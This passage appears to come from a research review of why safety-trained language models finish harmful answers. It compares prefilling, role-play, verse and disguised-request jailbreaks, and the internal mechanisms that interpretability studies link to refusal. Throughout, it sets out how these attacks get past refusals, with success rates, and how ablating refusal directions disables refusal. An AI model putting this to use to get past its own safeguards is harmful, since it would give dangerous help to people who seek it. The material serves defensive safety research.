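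They give two reasons. A late token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient as it passes back through the model's attention layers. An early token also influences every prediction after it, so the computation at early positions receives gradient from many terms of the loss, while the last token contributes only to its own term.

Bach and colleagues argue that the signal fades with distance from the start of the answer, whereas Lyu and colleagues argue that it fades as the model becomes more certain of the token. Their predictions differ if the base model gives a refusal's fortieth token a very low probability, p. Lyu and colleagues would expect a strong signal there because its size is 1 − p, while Bach and colleagues would expect a weak one because 39 tokens come before it.

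The argument from distance seems the weaker of the two. These language models process all positions of a training text in parallel, through the same layers and parameters, so the error at a late token updates those parameters directly, without passing back through the earlier tokens one by one. The second reason is sounder, but much of the extra gradient that reaches early positions helps predict later tokens. Training on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning, changes late predictions, which would be hard to explain if lateness alone weakened the signal. Qi and colleagues' gradient measurements don't show which account is right, because the tokens with large gradients were both early and surprising.

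Bach and colleagues look for signs of unfinished training in "base-favoured tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. At the start of answers, they counted about 45 such tokens for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. After the fifteenth token, the counts were about 35 and 25. The most common base-favoured tokens were line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and the end-of-text marker.

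These counts are difficult to interpret. Each model's token probabilities add up to one, so if two models differ, each must assign a higher probability to some tokens than the other does. Even complete training would therefore leave some tokens more probable under the base model. The count of such tokens is in fact highest at the start of the answer, where training changed the model most. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

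A more useful experiment lowered the scores of these tokens during generation, in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four tokens of the answer supplied, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of nine benchmark scores moved by less than two points, so the method had not simply broken the model. The adjustment only exaggerates differences that training had already produced. If exaggerating them restores safe behaviour, then safety training must have left something useful beyond the supplied opening, which counts against the strictest reading of shallow alignment. (The first free token was only the fifth, though, which is hardly deep.)

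Bach and colleagues also penalised the same tokens during further training and tested the models with longer openings. The attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only by about half on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, from 85.9% to 44.3%.

Young proves that the training signal disappears once the next word can no longer change the expected harm, which is another reason models may learn refusal only at the start of an answer. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, so more data or longer training of the same kind will not deepen it. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to return to a refusal, averaged over harmful openings that the model did not write. Young presents this as a change to the objective rather than the data, but it works by putting the model in situations that its own answers almost never produce. In practice,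 that is very close to what Qi and colleagues recommend.

The kind of training also affects how deep the change goes. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the output on safety prompts and low on general ones. In the *ShallowDefend* model, the divergence spreads across the assessment of the request, peaks near the decision and then fades. This is roughly what Young's proof would predict, since the decision determines what follows. Both results suggest that shallowness comes from particular training methods and is not a fixed property of models that write one token at a time.

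### Open models in 2026

Developers have known about prefilling since at least 2023, so tests of current models show whether ordinary progress has fixed the weakness. The broadest evidence comes from Struppek and colleagues, who tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 strategies for writing the opening of the answer, with five variants of each, and counted a success only when two automated judges both rated the output as strongly helpful to the harmful purpose.

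For most of the large recent models, the success rate of the best single strategy ranged from 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) to more than 90% (Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and others). Counting a request as a success if any strategy worked brought the rate close to 100% for nearly every model. The judges did not check whether the harmful information was correct, and the requests needed little reasoning, so the figures measure how often the models complied more than how dangerous their answers were.

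Larger models were generally no safer, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were somewhat more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues infer that training data matter more than parameter count. This would be expected under the coverage view, since models in one family tend to share their safety data. But the comparison pools all 23 strategies, and most rates are near 100%, so an effect of model size would be hard to detect.

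Two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer, were partial exceptions. Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful help on about 32% of requests with the best general strategy and 75% with all of them pooled. Openings written for that model raised the single-strategy figure to between 55% and 84%. When the supplied text came at the start of its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful help on only 25% of requests, even with all strategies pooled. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. The rate rose to at least 99% when the supplied text came in the final answer.

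The GPT-OSS result is one of the better pieces of evidence for the coverage view. The same model, presumably with the same general tendency to continue, resisted in its reasoning but complied in its final answer. Most likely, its training had included judging requests during the reasoning but not breaking off a final answer. However, a model that starts in the final answer also skips the reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

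Other results from the survey fit this explanation less well. Averaged over six large models, some strategies succeeded less than 20% of the time and the best about 74%. If safety training covered only the first few tokens, any text that got the model past them should work about equally well. The content of the opening therefore matters too, perhaps because some openings commit the model more firmly to a harmful answer.

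Smaller open models, including two from 2026, show the same weakness. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested four models on three sets of harmful requests before applying its defence. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three sets for three of these models, in per cent, as scored by a trained classifier.

| Model | Asked outright | Short opening supplied | 500 tokens supplied |
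|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2–10 | 54–65 | 88–90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0–1 | 64–79 | 83–92 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0–5 | 81–89 | 91–94 |

The two newer models refused plain requests more reliably than Llama 3.1 but did no better once an answer had begun. This is what one would expect if developers had improved only the refusals that ordinary tests measure. Long openings were more effective than short ones at getting the models to continue, which might mean that models become more likely to continue as the amount of harmful text grows. But the long openings also contained much more specific content, so length may not be the reason.

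Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, found a lower rate in a larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026. It complied with none of 100 harmful requests when asked outright, but with 19 or 56 when they supplied an opening, depending on the opening. With the weaker opening, it wrote more than a sentence of harmful text before stopping in another 22 cases. Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with at most 1%, and Brůna and colleagues conclude that developers can fix the problem. That seems right, but outsiders can't tell how much of the resistance comes from training and how much from other protections around the model.

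### Where the two views part

If models finish harmful content because they weren't trained on examples of refusing partway through an answer, adding those examples should fix the failure. The failure should reappear wherever examples are missing if the cause is instead the drive to continue. These predictions overlap, because a gap in training would also let the failure recur in situations unlike the new examples. The two explanations differ over how much an example should change the model's behavior in situations that don't resemble it.

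Refusal at the start of an answer generalizes broadly. A few thousand examples were enough to teach Llama 2 to decline many requests that weren't among them. On the coverage view, models should be able to learn to stop midway in the same way, and training on some harmful beginnings should carry over to other topics, lengths and positions. The single-drive view holds that the model continues by default and that each set of examples teaches an exception. In that case the exceptions should stay narrow, and an attacker should be able to find cases they don't cover.

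The evidence is mixed. In Tsui's experiment, about 5,000 examples were enough to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to correct its own mistakes, which suggests that the default can change quite broadly. But Lyu and colleagues found that models trained to recover from harmful openings remained much more vulnerable to harmful passages placed later. The drive may persist, or the examples may have covered too few positions. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to vary the positions in the training examples and test on positions, topics and kinds of text absent from training.

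Missing examples explain why a model has not learned to stop, but not why it goes on with the harmful answer instead of changing the subject or trailing off. The coverage view therefore still relies on the model's ordinary tendency to continue, but holds that this tendency does not have to be weakened.

Long harmless texts can also help test whether models finish harmful answers only because they lack practice at stopping partway. If so, a model could learn to break off instructions for a poison and still finish a long murder mystery as well as before. If safety instead requires making the model less inclined to stay consistent with what it has already written, the same training should make it more likely to abandon the novel, drift from its plot or interrupt it with a refusal. The test needs long texts because short factual questions would not reveal these problems, and it should include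 some harmless texts whose first pages look alarming.

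## The case that several different failures look alike

The coherence drive and the gap in training both explain harmful completions as a single failure. Attack success rates don't show that there is only one, because they count harmful answers without recording how the model came to write them. At least four faults could produce such answers, and they need different remedies.

### Four faults with the same result

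A model may begin to answer before it has registered what the request is about (late recognition), as happened in a case that Anthropic traced inside one of its models. It may have registered the harm, but the words already in its answer make continuing more probable than declining (outweighed refusal). It may take a harmful answer to be the expected one because of the context, such as a role-play or perhaps a run of earlier examples (misled inference). Or it may never have learned to decline, and a separate filter missed the content (missing refusal), which could be common in video systems.

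The table lists the expected signs and remedies for each failure. The harm representation is internal activity that indicates the model registers a request as harmful.

| Fault | Inside the model | Should help | Should not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late recognition | Harm representation weak at the end of the request, stronger once the answer names the subject | Training on disguised requests; checking the answer as it grows | Firmer refusal of requests the model already recognises |
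| Outweighed refusal | Harm representation strong; refusal activity drops after the opening | Recovery examples | Better recognition of harmful requests |
| Misled inference | Harm representation strong at the request; refusal activity already weak before the answer's first word | Refusal training in the same contexts, with harmless requests alongside | Protection only against supplied openings |
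| Missing refusal | Harm perhaps readable, but no refusal activity for it to trigger | Wider filter coverage, or refusal training | Restoring a refusal state, since the model has none |

A real case may involve more than one of these failures. For example, by the time the subject of a disguised request becomes clear, the answer may already contain enough harmful text that the model is more likely to continue than to refuse.

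### Where the refusal disappears

Prefilling and role-play both get plainly worded harmful requests answered, but they seem to defeat refusal at different places in the text.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied prefilling in four small chat models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, scored each request for harm from 0 to 1. Requests that the models answered averaged between 0.91 and 0.98, about the same as requests they refused. The probe read the last token of the request, before the supplied opening, so the opening could not have changed the score. The result rules out late recognition for these requests.

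With a weaker opening, one of the models refused 41 requests and answered 29. The harm score then partly predicted which requests it would refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63 to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. We would expect this if the harm signal and the opening have opposite effects on whether the model refuses, though 70 requests is a small sample.

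Kwon also tried to reverse the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 260 requests to calculate the average difference between the model's internal state when refusing and when complying. Adding that difference early in the answers to 100 other requests raised the refusal rate from about zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size did not restore any refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

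For role-play, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form. Let r be the average difference in internal state between the two kinds when a user asks plainly, and d the same difference inside the role-play. Their score is

(d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the role-play left the difference intact along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. The scores come from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the later layers, requests that the models answered only under role-play scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer, before its first word. At those same tokens, requests that the models still refused under role-play scored 0.26 to 0.30.

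Two of the three models also lost a standard system message in the role-play condition, which may have contributed. Gemma-2-9B has no system message and showed the same pattern, so this is probably a minor problem.

A supplied opening can't affect the model before the answer begins, but role-play had already weakened the refusal-related difference by then. This fits misled inference better than outweighed refusal. The remedy was also less selective. With no persona in the prompt, shifting the internal state against the effect of the fictional scenario cut harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 71.7 in Gemma. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Gemma, at least, the edit mostly made the model refuse, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

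Blocking a model's access to the supplied opening can reduce harmful content without producing refusals. Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the opening, so the model could no longer draw on those tokens directly. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful content fell from 51% of answers to 18%, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. In the base version, which has no refusal to restore, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but the answers degraded instead of turning into refusals. Blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens left the base model's harmful content at 64%.

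This result partly supports the single-drive view, because the opening influenced a model with no safety training about as much as it influenced one that had learned to refuse. But the view is an incomplete guide to remedies, because weakening that influence produced some refusals only in the model that had learned to refuse.

### Disguised requests

Late recognition is harder to establish, because the disguise may mislead the probe as well as the model.

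Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, gave Qwen3-14B 2,397 harmful prompts, half in prose and half rewritten as verse. The model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the verse. In a smaller test on 30 pairs, no single poetic device accounted for the difference. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven refusals into harmful answers, but in those cases it had also removed explicit harmful words. Only adding the prose's explicit vocabulary to the verse, and removing it from the prose, changed the outcome consistently. If refusal depends partly on such words, the model probably gave some of these answers because it didn't recognize the request as harmful.

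The team also summarised where the model directed its attention while it wrote the first 50 tokens. From these summaries, a linear classifier could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but within verse or prose alone it could predict whether an answer would be harmful only about 66% of the time. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model processes poetic style largely separately from harmful content. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because averaged attention doesn't measure how the model represents harm and could easily miss a signal elsewhere in the model.

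Probes can also fail on unfamiliar phrasing. Kwon's probe scored 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like its training data but only 0.49 on unsafe requests phrased differently. A low harm score on a poem or a coded request may therefore mean that the model has not recognized the harm, or only that the probe was not trained on harm expressed that way. To show late recognition, a study would need to use a probe that works across styles and find that its score rises as the answer makes the subject explicit.

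### Comparing many attacks in the same model

Early comparisons suggested a common mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) examined 24 types of attack on Vicuna-13B, an open model with fairly light safety training. It measured the average change that one type of attack caused in the model's internal activity, then subtracted that change while the model answered prompts of another type. This usually stopped the second type of attack, and did so far more often than random changes did, though some pairings still had a substantial success rate (55% in one case). The harm signal fell in most but not all types of successful attack.

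A correction can work on many attacks without undoing a common cause. If it pushes the model strongly enough towards refusal, it will stop them however they work, just as the scenario edit made Gemma refuse harmless requests.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal features that predict success are the same across attacks. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and, with some further prompts, collected 10,800 attempts on each of five open models. On methods included in their training, probes that read the end of the prompt predicted success with at least 70% accuracy in every model and over 80% in three. The researchers then withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn. Mean accuracy on the withheld method was between 41% and 64% in four models, depending on the model and the type of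 probe, and between 74% and 79% in Ministral-8B.

This is the best evidence here against a simple shared signature, but the drop has another possible explanation. Methods differed greatly in how often they worked. In Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could score well on familiar methods by identifying the method and predicting its usual result. That wouldn't help with a new method, even if every attack worked the same way inside the model. Balancing successes and failures within each method would remove this shortcut. Kirch and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared features that their probes couldn't detect.

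Ministral is an exception, and according to Kirch and colleagues, it had no explicit safety training. Perhaps an attack's success against such a model depends mainly on whether the model can follow the prompt, which would look similar across attacks.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct argument for a general pattern. It studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and identified attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, whose output favours either agreeing or refusing words. The table gives the average activity of one head of each kind in Llama-2-7B. The paper scaled these values so that 1 is the agreement head's usual level on harmless requests and the refusal head's usual level on harmful ones.

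| Input | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Request with a computer-optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Request inside nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Request in an automatically evolved template | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The suffix left the refusal head fully active and raised the agreement head to match it, which looks like refusal being outweighed. Fiction almost completely deactivated the refusal head. The evolved template also weakened the refusal head, but activated the agreement head only slightly. The effect also depends on the model, since one attack that rewrites and nests the request left the refusal head at 0.38 in Llama-2-7B and at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B.

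He and colleagues nevertheless argue for one mechanism, because attacks that shifted these heads more also made a probe score the prompt as safer. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models, so one measure accounts for roughly 41 to 62% of the variation in the other. Part of that correlation is built in, because they measured the heads using the words that best matched the probe's own direction, so the two measures are not independent. The correlation seems good evidence that the attacks have something in common, but the table makes it hard to believe that they all do the same thing.

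Newer models differ as well. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 100 harmful requests, each asked plainly and in nine altered forms. For every prompt, they took the 100 most probable first tokens of the answer, forced each in turn and sampled 100 continuations. This gave an estimate of

h(v) = p(harmful answer | prompt, first token v)

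They then looked at cases where the most probable first token under attack led to harm at least half the time, and checked the same token under the plain request. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7% of these tokens were already among the plain request's 100 most probable first tokens but had mostly led to safe responses there, so the altered prompt changed what followed the same opening. In Gemma 4, 75.6% were not in the plain request's top 100 at all. Gemma 3 was more mixed, and in 18.8% of its cases the token had been just as risky under the plain request. These categories don't establish causes, because a change of language or format brings in new first words whether or not it affects refusal.

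The remedy lowered the score of each possible first token in proportion to its estimated risk. Against the strongest attack on each request, which could change once the remedy was in place, it reduced the chance of a harmful answer by 9.3% in Gemma 3, 26.8% in Gemma 4 and 86.9% in Qwen 3.8. Averaged over all nine attacks, the reduction was about half in both Gemma models and 87% in Qwen. Under the strongest attacks, 93% of Gemma 3's candidate openings were high-risk, compared with 40% of Qwen's. When a prompt makes almost any first token lead to harm, protecting the first token can't do much. The Qwen figures call for some caution because a compressed version of the same model judged all the answers.

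### Whether the faults share a final step

Someone who believes in a single cause can accept all of this and reply that different triggers act through one final mechanism. But any successful attack leaves the model favouring harm, so the reply is informative only if they can identify an earlier internal state that all the attacks change and that determines whether the model refuses.

The link between detecting harm and refusing is the obvious candidate. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers, so a prompt could activate the harmfulness direction without activating the refusal direction. It suggests that some successful attacks exploit this gap, and proposes training that couples the two directions. Coupling should help against misled inference, and might help against outweighed refusal if the link stays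 active while the model answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues examined how role-play acts within the same model. The fictional scenario acted largely through three attention heads in layer 15. Replacing their output with what they produce without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the largest effect came from a feed-forward module in layer 10, at 33.3 points. The scenario and the instructions could act first in different places and still share a final step, but tests of later modules found no dependence beyond that of matched controls. Those tests covered only a few modules, so a shared step could still lie elsewhere.

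There was some evidence that the effects of two model components overlapped within the closing instructions. On a set of 32 request pairs, replacing the feed-forward module cut harmful answers by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing a group of attention heads cut them by 34.4. Replacing both cut them by 53.1, well below the 75 points expected if the effects were independent and additive. The two may feed the same later computation, or there may have been few harmful answers left to prevent.

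A stronger test would take a candidate state from plain requests that the model refuses and insert it into the same model during prefilling, role-play and disguised wording, testing each separately. If the three failures share a step, the model should refuse again in all three cases. It should still answer harmless requests in the same settings, and random changes of equal size should have little effect. Kwon's edit came close to meeting this standard, but only for prefilling.

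Researchers should also hold the candidate state at the value it has when the model refuses, while letting the attack affect everything else. If the model still gives harmful answers, the attack has another route to the output. If the state does control refusal, copying it from a successful attack into a plain harmful request should make the model comply. Resemblance between attacks would not predict these results, because two attacks can produce similar average activity when both use long prompts or fictional language. In that case, changing the activity would have little effect on refusal.

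Training can test whether two failures share a cause without first finding the state behind them. Suppose training a model to resist only role-play attacks lowers the success rate of prefilling from 60% to 20%. If the model still refuses 5% of harmless requests, the two failures probably share something specific. If it now refuses 40% of them, it may only be refusing more often in general.

Even if some of the four faults shared a final step, the four would not be a single fault. A model that has not detected the harm has no input for that step, and a model without refusal training lacks the step.

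## Whether the model recognises the harm while it continues

A model that continues harmful content may or may not recognise the harm, and the explanations lead to different predictions about this. If a single drive for consistency is responsible, the model should show internal signs of recognising the harm, but the drive to continue the text should outweigh them. If the cause is a gap in training, those signs may be just as strong, but the model has not learned to stop in response to them after the first few words. If there are several faults, the model should recognise the harm under some attacks but not others.

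### Harm and refusal as separate signals

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the average point for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones, and took the difference between them, r, as a direction. They then removed that direction from every internal state h:

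h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. If a state has a component of 3 units along r̂, the edit sets that component to 0 and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. After this edit, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests lost most of their ability to refuse. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests.

It was less clear whether r represented harmfulness or refusal, because the requests on one side of the comparison were both harmful and refused. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the answer. At the end of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was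 harmful. Just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the states for harmful requests that it went on to answer grouped with those for harmless requests.

To test whether these groupings matter, the team added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, but pushing its internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". That is the opposite of a refusal word, so the direction must encode more than a tendency to refuse.

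When Zhao and colleagues pushed the model along the refusal direction, it mostly still replied "No", which they take as a sign that its judgement of the request had not changed. This half of the test is weaker because "No" is close to a refusal, so a direction that merely promotes refusing words would give the same result. When a reader raised a similar point, the team accepted that their refusal direction may work in this shallow way.

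One direction for refusal is probably too few. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, though refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability or information. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Kwon also found that refusal was spread out. On the 70 requests that a weakened opening had split into refused and answered, the best single direction ranked a refused request above an answered one 73% of the time, while a probe using the whole internal state managed about 85%. (In SmolLM2, the model that refused least reliably to begin with, a single direction did as well as the full probe.)

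Because the signals for harm and refusal are separate, a model can have a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal at the same time. Zhao and colleagues saw this with some attacks on the prompt. The separation doesn't explain why the refusal signal is weak.

### A disguised request, traced word by word

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed one partly successful attack through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Their method, circuit tracing, approximates part of the model's computation with many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or the end of a sentence. For a chosen output word, the method draws a graph of the features that made the word more or less likely, and of the features that activated those. The researchers then suppress or strengthen features in the model itself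 and check whether the output changes as the graph suggests.

The first prompt was a plain request for instructions to make a weapon. The model's features for the weapon combined with its features for making things, and together these activated features for harmful requests, which promoted the first word of a refusal.

The attack hid the weapon's name, so the model had to assemble it from pieces. The graph showed that Claude wrote the name correctly without first understanding the request and deciding to comply. Separate pathways each contributed some of the letters, and nothing in the model combined them into the concept before the word was written. The model also gave a total probability of about 10% to misspellings of the word's ending, which would be odd if it already represented the whole word.

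Writing the name did not trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their levels under the plain request. The next few words came mostly from copying and grammar. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model now had both the subject and the request for instructions but had not connected them. When they artificially activated a feature for making the weapon as the name appeared, the harmful-request features came on and the model could refuse at once. Activating features for the weapon in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The successful edit used ten times the feature's natural strength, so it shows that the missing link would have been enough, but it is weaker evidence of how strong a link the model normally needs.

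The model made the connection itself after restating the request in its answer. Its features for making the weapon then reached about 80% of their level under the plain request. After that, the chance that the model would stop partway through its answer rose and fell.

| Point in the answer | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|
| After restating the request | About 5% |
| After the first verb of the instructions | About 30% |
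| After the first specific detail | Very low until the clause or sentence ended |
| Start of the next sentence | The model refused |

The simple calculation with ten sentences uses a constant chance of stopping at every step, which is clearly wrong for this answer. If answers stopped early only at the first two rows, about two thirds of them (0.95 × 0.70) would reach a specific detail. After that, the model listed further details until it reached a grammatical place to stop.

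The sentence boundary contributed to the refusal. Features that respond to a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote the word "However", which began the refusal. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features and held the model's attention fixed, it still refused, but without the "However". When they suppressed the features but let attention change, it kept complying. The boundary therefore seems to matter mainly through attention, which the method does not trace. Answers without punctuation also tended to continue longer before any refusal, as one would expect if the model can refuse only after a sentence ends.

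Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Features that keep a sentence grammatical and consistent push the model to finish it even after it has detected that it should refuse. This is a fair description of the later part of the answer, but it leaves out the earlier part, in which the model had little to detect.

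Claude therefore recognised the harm late, and the drive to finish the sentence then outweighed its refusal. This favours the view that several faults are involved, and suggests that the coherence drive played a real but short-lived part. The near certainty lasted for one sentence, whereas autoregressive consistency, in the formal sense, would have held for the rest of the answer. The result is also some evidence against the strictest version of the coverage view, on which a model that begins to comply has never learned to stop, because Claude stopped after a sentence. However, its training data are not public and may well have included answers that begin to comply and then stop.

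These findings all come from one prompt. When a single word of the disguise was changed, the model had a high probability of refusing just after it restated the request, compared with 5% for the original prompt. Lindsey and colleagues warn that other attacks may work quite differently. According to Anthropic's summary, the method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

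### An answer that opens with a refusal

If grammatical constraints can keep a model from abandoning a harmful sentence, they should also keep it from abandoning a refusal. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey found such a case by accident and reported it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), whose results are meant to be treated as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting.

Researchers tried a lighter disguise of the same weapon request on Claude 3.5 Haiku, expecting it to be more willing than with the plain request. It refused, seemingly more readily than before. The graph contained no features specific to making the weapon, which suggested that the verb in the request had played little part in the refusal. The researchers then changed the verb, asking how to detect the weapon instead. The model still refused, and its first sentence wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create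 one. It did answer the same harmless question when asked in plain words.

The error is easy to explain given the opening words, because a sentence that begins by declining to provide something needs an object that the model would decline to provide. According to the graph, the model combined the weapon from the question with a tendency to name a harmful activity, and wrote that it would not help create the weapon. Chen and Lindsey conclude that grammatical coherence "cuts both ways".

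Two edits to the model's features tested this. Suppressing the features for refusal made the sentence end with an accurate description of the question, a subject the model doesn't normally refuse. Suppressing the features for the weapon's name made it end with an activity unrelated to weapons that the model does refuse. In both cases, the ending fit the features that were still active.

This is good evidence that the tendency to finish a sentence coherently applies to refusals as well as to harmful content. Qi and colleagues had seen something similar in base models, which mostly continued refusing when given the first few words of a refusal. Here, a commercial chat model did so after writing the opening itself. Coherence explains how the sentence continued, but not why the model began to refuse a harmless question. The reason is unknown because the graph traced the harmful-request features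 mostly to error nodes, the part of the computation that the method cannot interpret. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelling resembled attacks the model had learned to refuse in training, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

The model fully answered the same harmless question under the original, heavier disguise, so the refusal probably had more to do with how the request looked than with what it meant.

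### Attention heads that pull in opposite directions

Circuit tracing needs a purpose-built set of features and hours of work for each prompt. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a coarser method that let them test hundreds of requests. They studied an attack that is in effect a form of prefilling, because it moves a short invitation to continue from the user's message to the start of the model's answer.

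A search for the responsible attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 of them, found that only a small number mattered much, mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The search used path patching, which runs the model on two versions of an input, copies a single head's output from one run into the other, and measures how far the model's next-token predictions move. As the paper defines it, the score for this effect would be highest for a head that changes nothing. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, and the later tests don't depend on the score.

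The team then silenced the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if silencing it raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if silencing it lowered the rate. As a further check, they multiplied the output of selected heads by five and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads × 5 | Three continuation heads × 5 |
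|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

One continuation head accounted for most of the effect. Amplifying it alone raised the AdvBench rate from 16.0% to 53.9%, whereas a single safety head lowered it only to 11.7%.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack arises from competition between the model's drive to continue and its safety training. The table does show that different components push the outcome in opposite directions. It is less clear that one of them is a drive to continue, because the continuation heads were labelled using only harmful answers. A head that generally favours doing what the user asks would pass the same test. A continuation head should also affect how the model extends a harmless story or finishes a half-written list, but the experiments do not test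 this. What a head can do at five times its usual strength also differs from what it does normally. The attack succeeded on only 16% of AdvBench requests in the unchanged model, so at their usual strength those heads were evidently too weak to determine the outcome in most cases.

Deng and colleagues also cut the answers off at 32 tokens, roughly one long sentence. At that length, the Claude 3.5 Haiku answer that Lindsey and colleagues traced would have counted as a failure, even though the model turned to a refusal soon after. The head experiments are therefore evidence about how an answer starts, but they provide very little evidence about whether the model would have stopped.

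A second experiment measured recognition more directly, using a test from Zhao and colleagues in which the model must reply affirmatively to harmful requests and negatively to harmless ones. Llama-2 identified 89.0% of AdvBench requests as harmful in its normal state, 51.5% with its safety heads silenced and 96.2% with them amplified fivefold, so the heads evidently help this model recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, silencing the safety heads left recognition at 97.1%. Amplifying them fivefold cut it to 44.6%, apparently because the model began to refuse where the test called for an affirmative reply. Qwen's safety heads therefore seem to carry out the refusal but play little part in recognising the harm.

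So the same attack, studied in the same way, involved a different kind of safety component in each model. This is some evidence that there are several faults, even though the paper presents its findings as a single conflict. Both models are old (2023 and 2024), and Deng and colleagues leave larger models and other kinds of attack to later work. They did, however, use the heads to steer both models towards refusing.

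### When the rival is a letter

Other tendencies can compete with refusal even when the model has no harmful text to continue. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of the same hazardous questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. In the multiple-choice version, Llama answered the questions it usually refused in open form about as accurately as the ones it never refused.

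The team used a tuned lens to see at which layers each outcome took shape. The lens converts the internal state at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. With an open question, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from about layer 11 in both models. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply over a few middle layers (15 to 18 in Llama), while that of the refusal word stayed near zero throughout.

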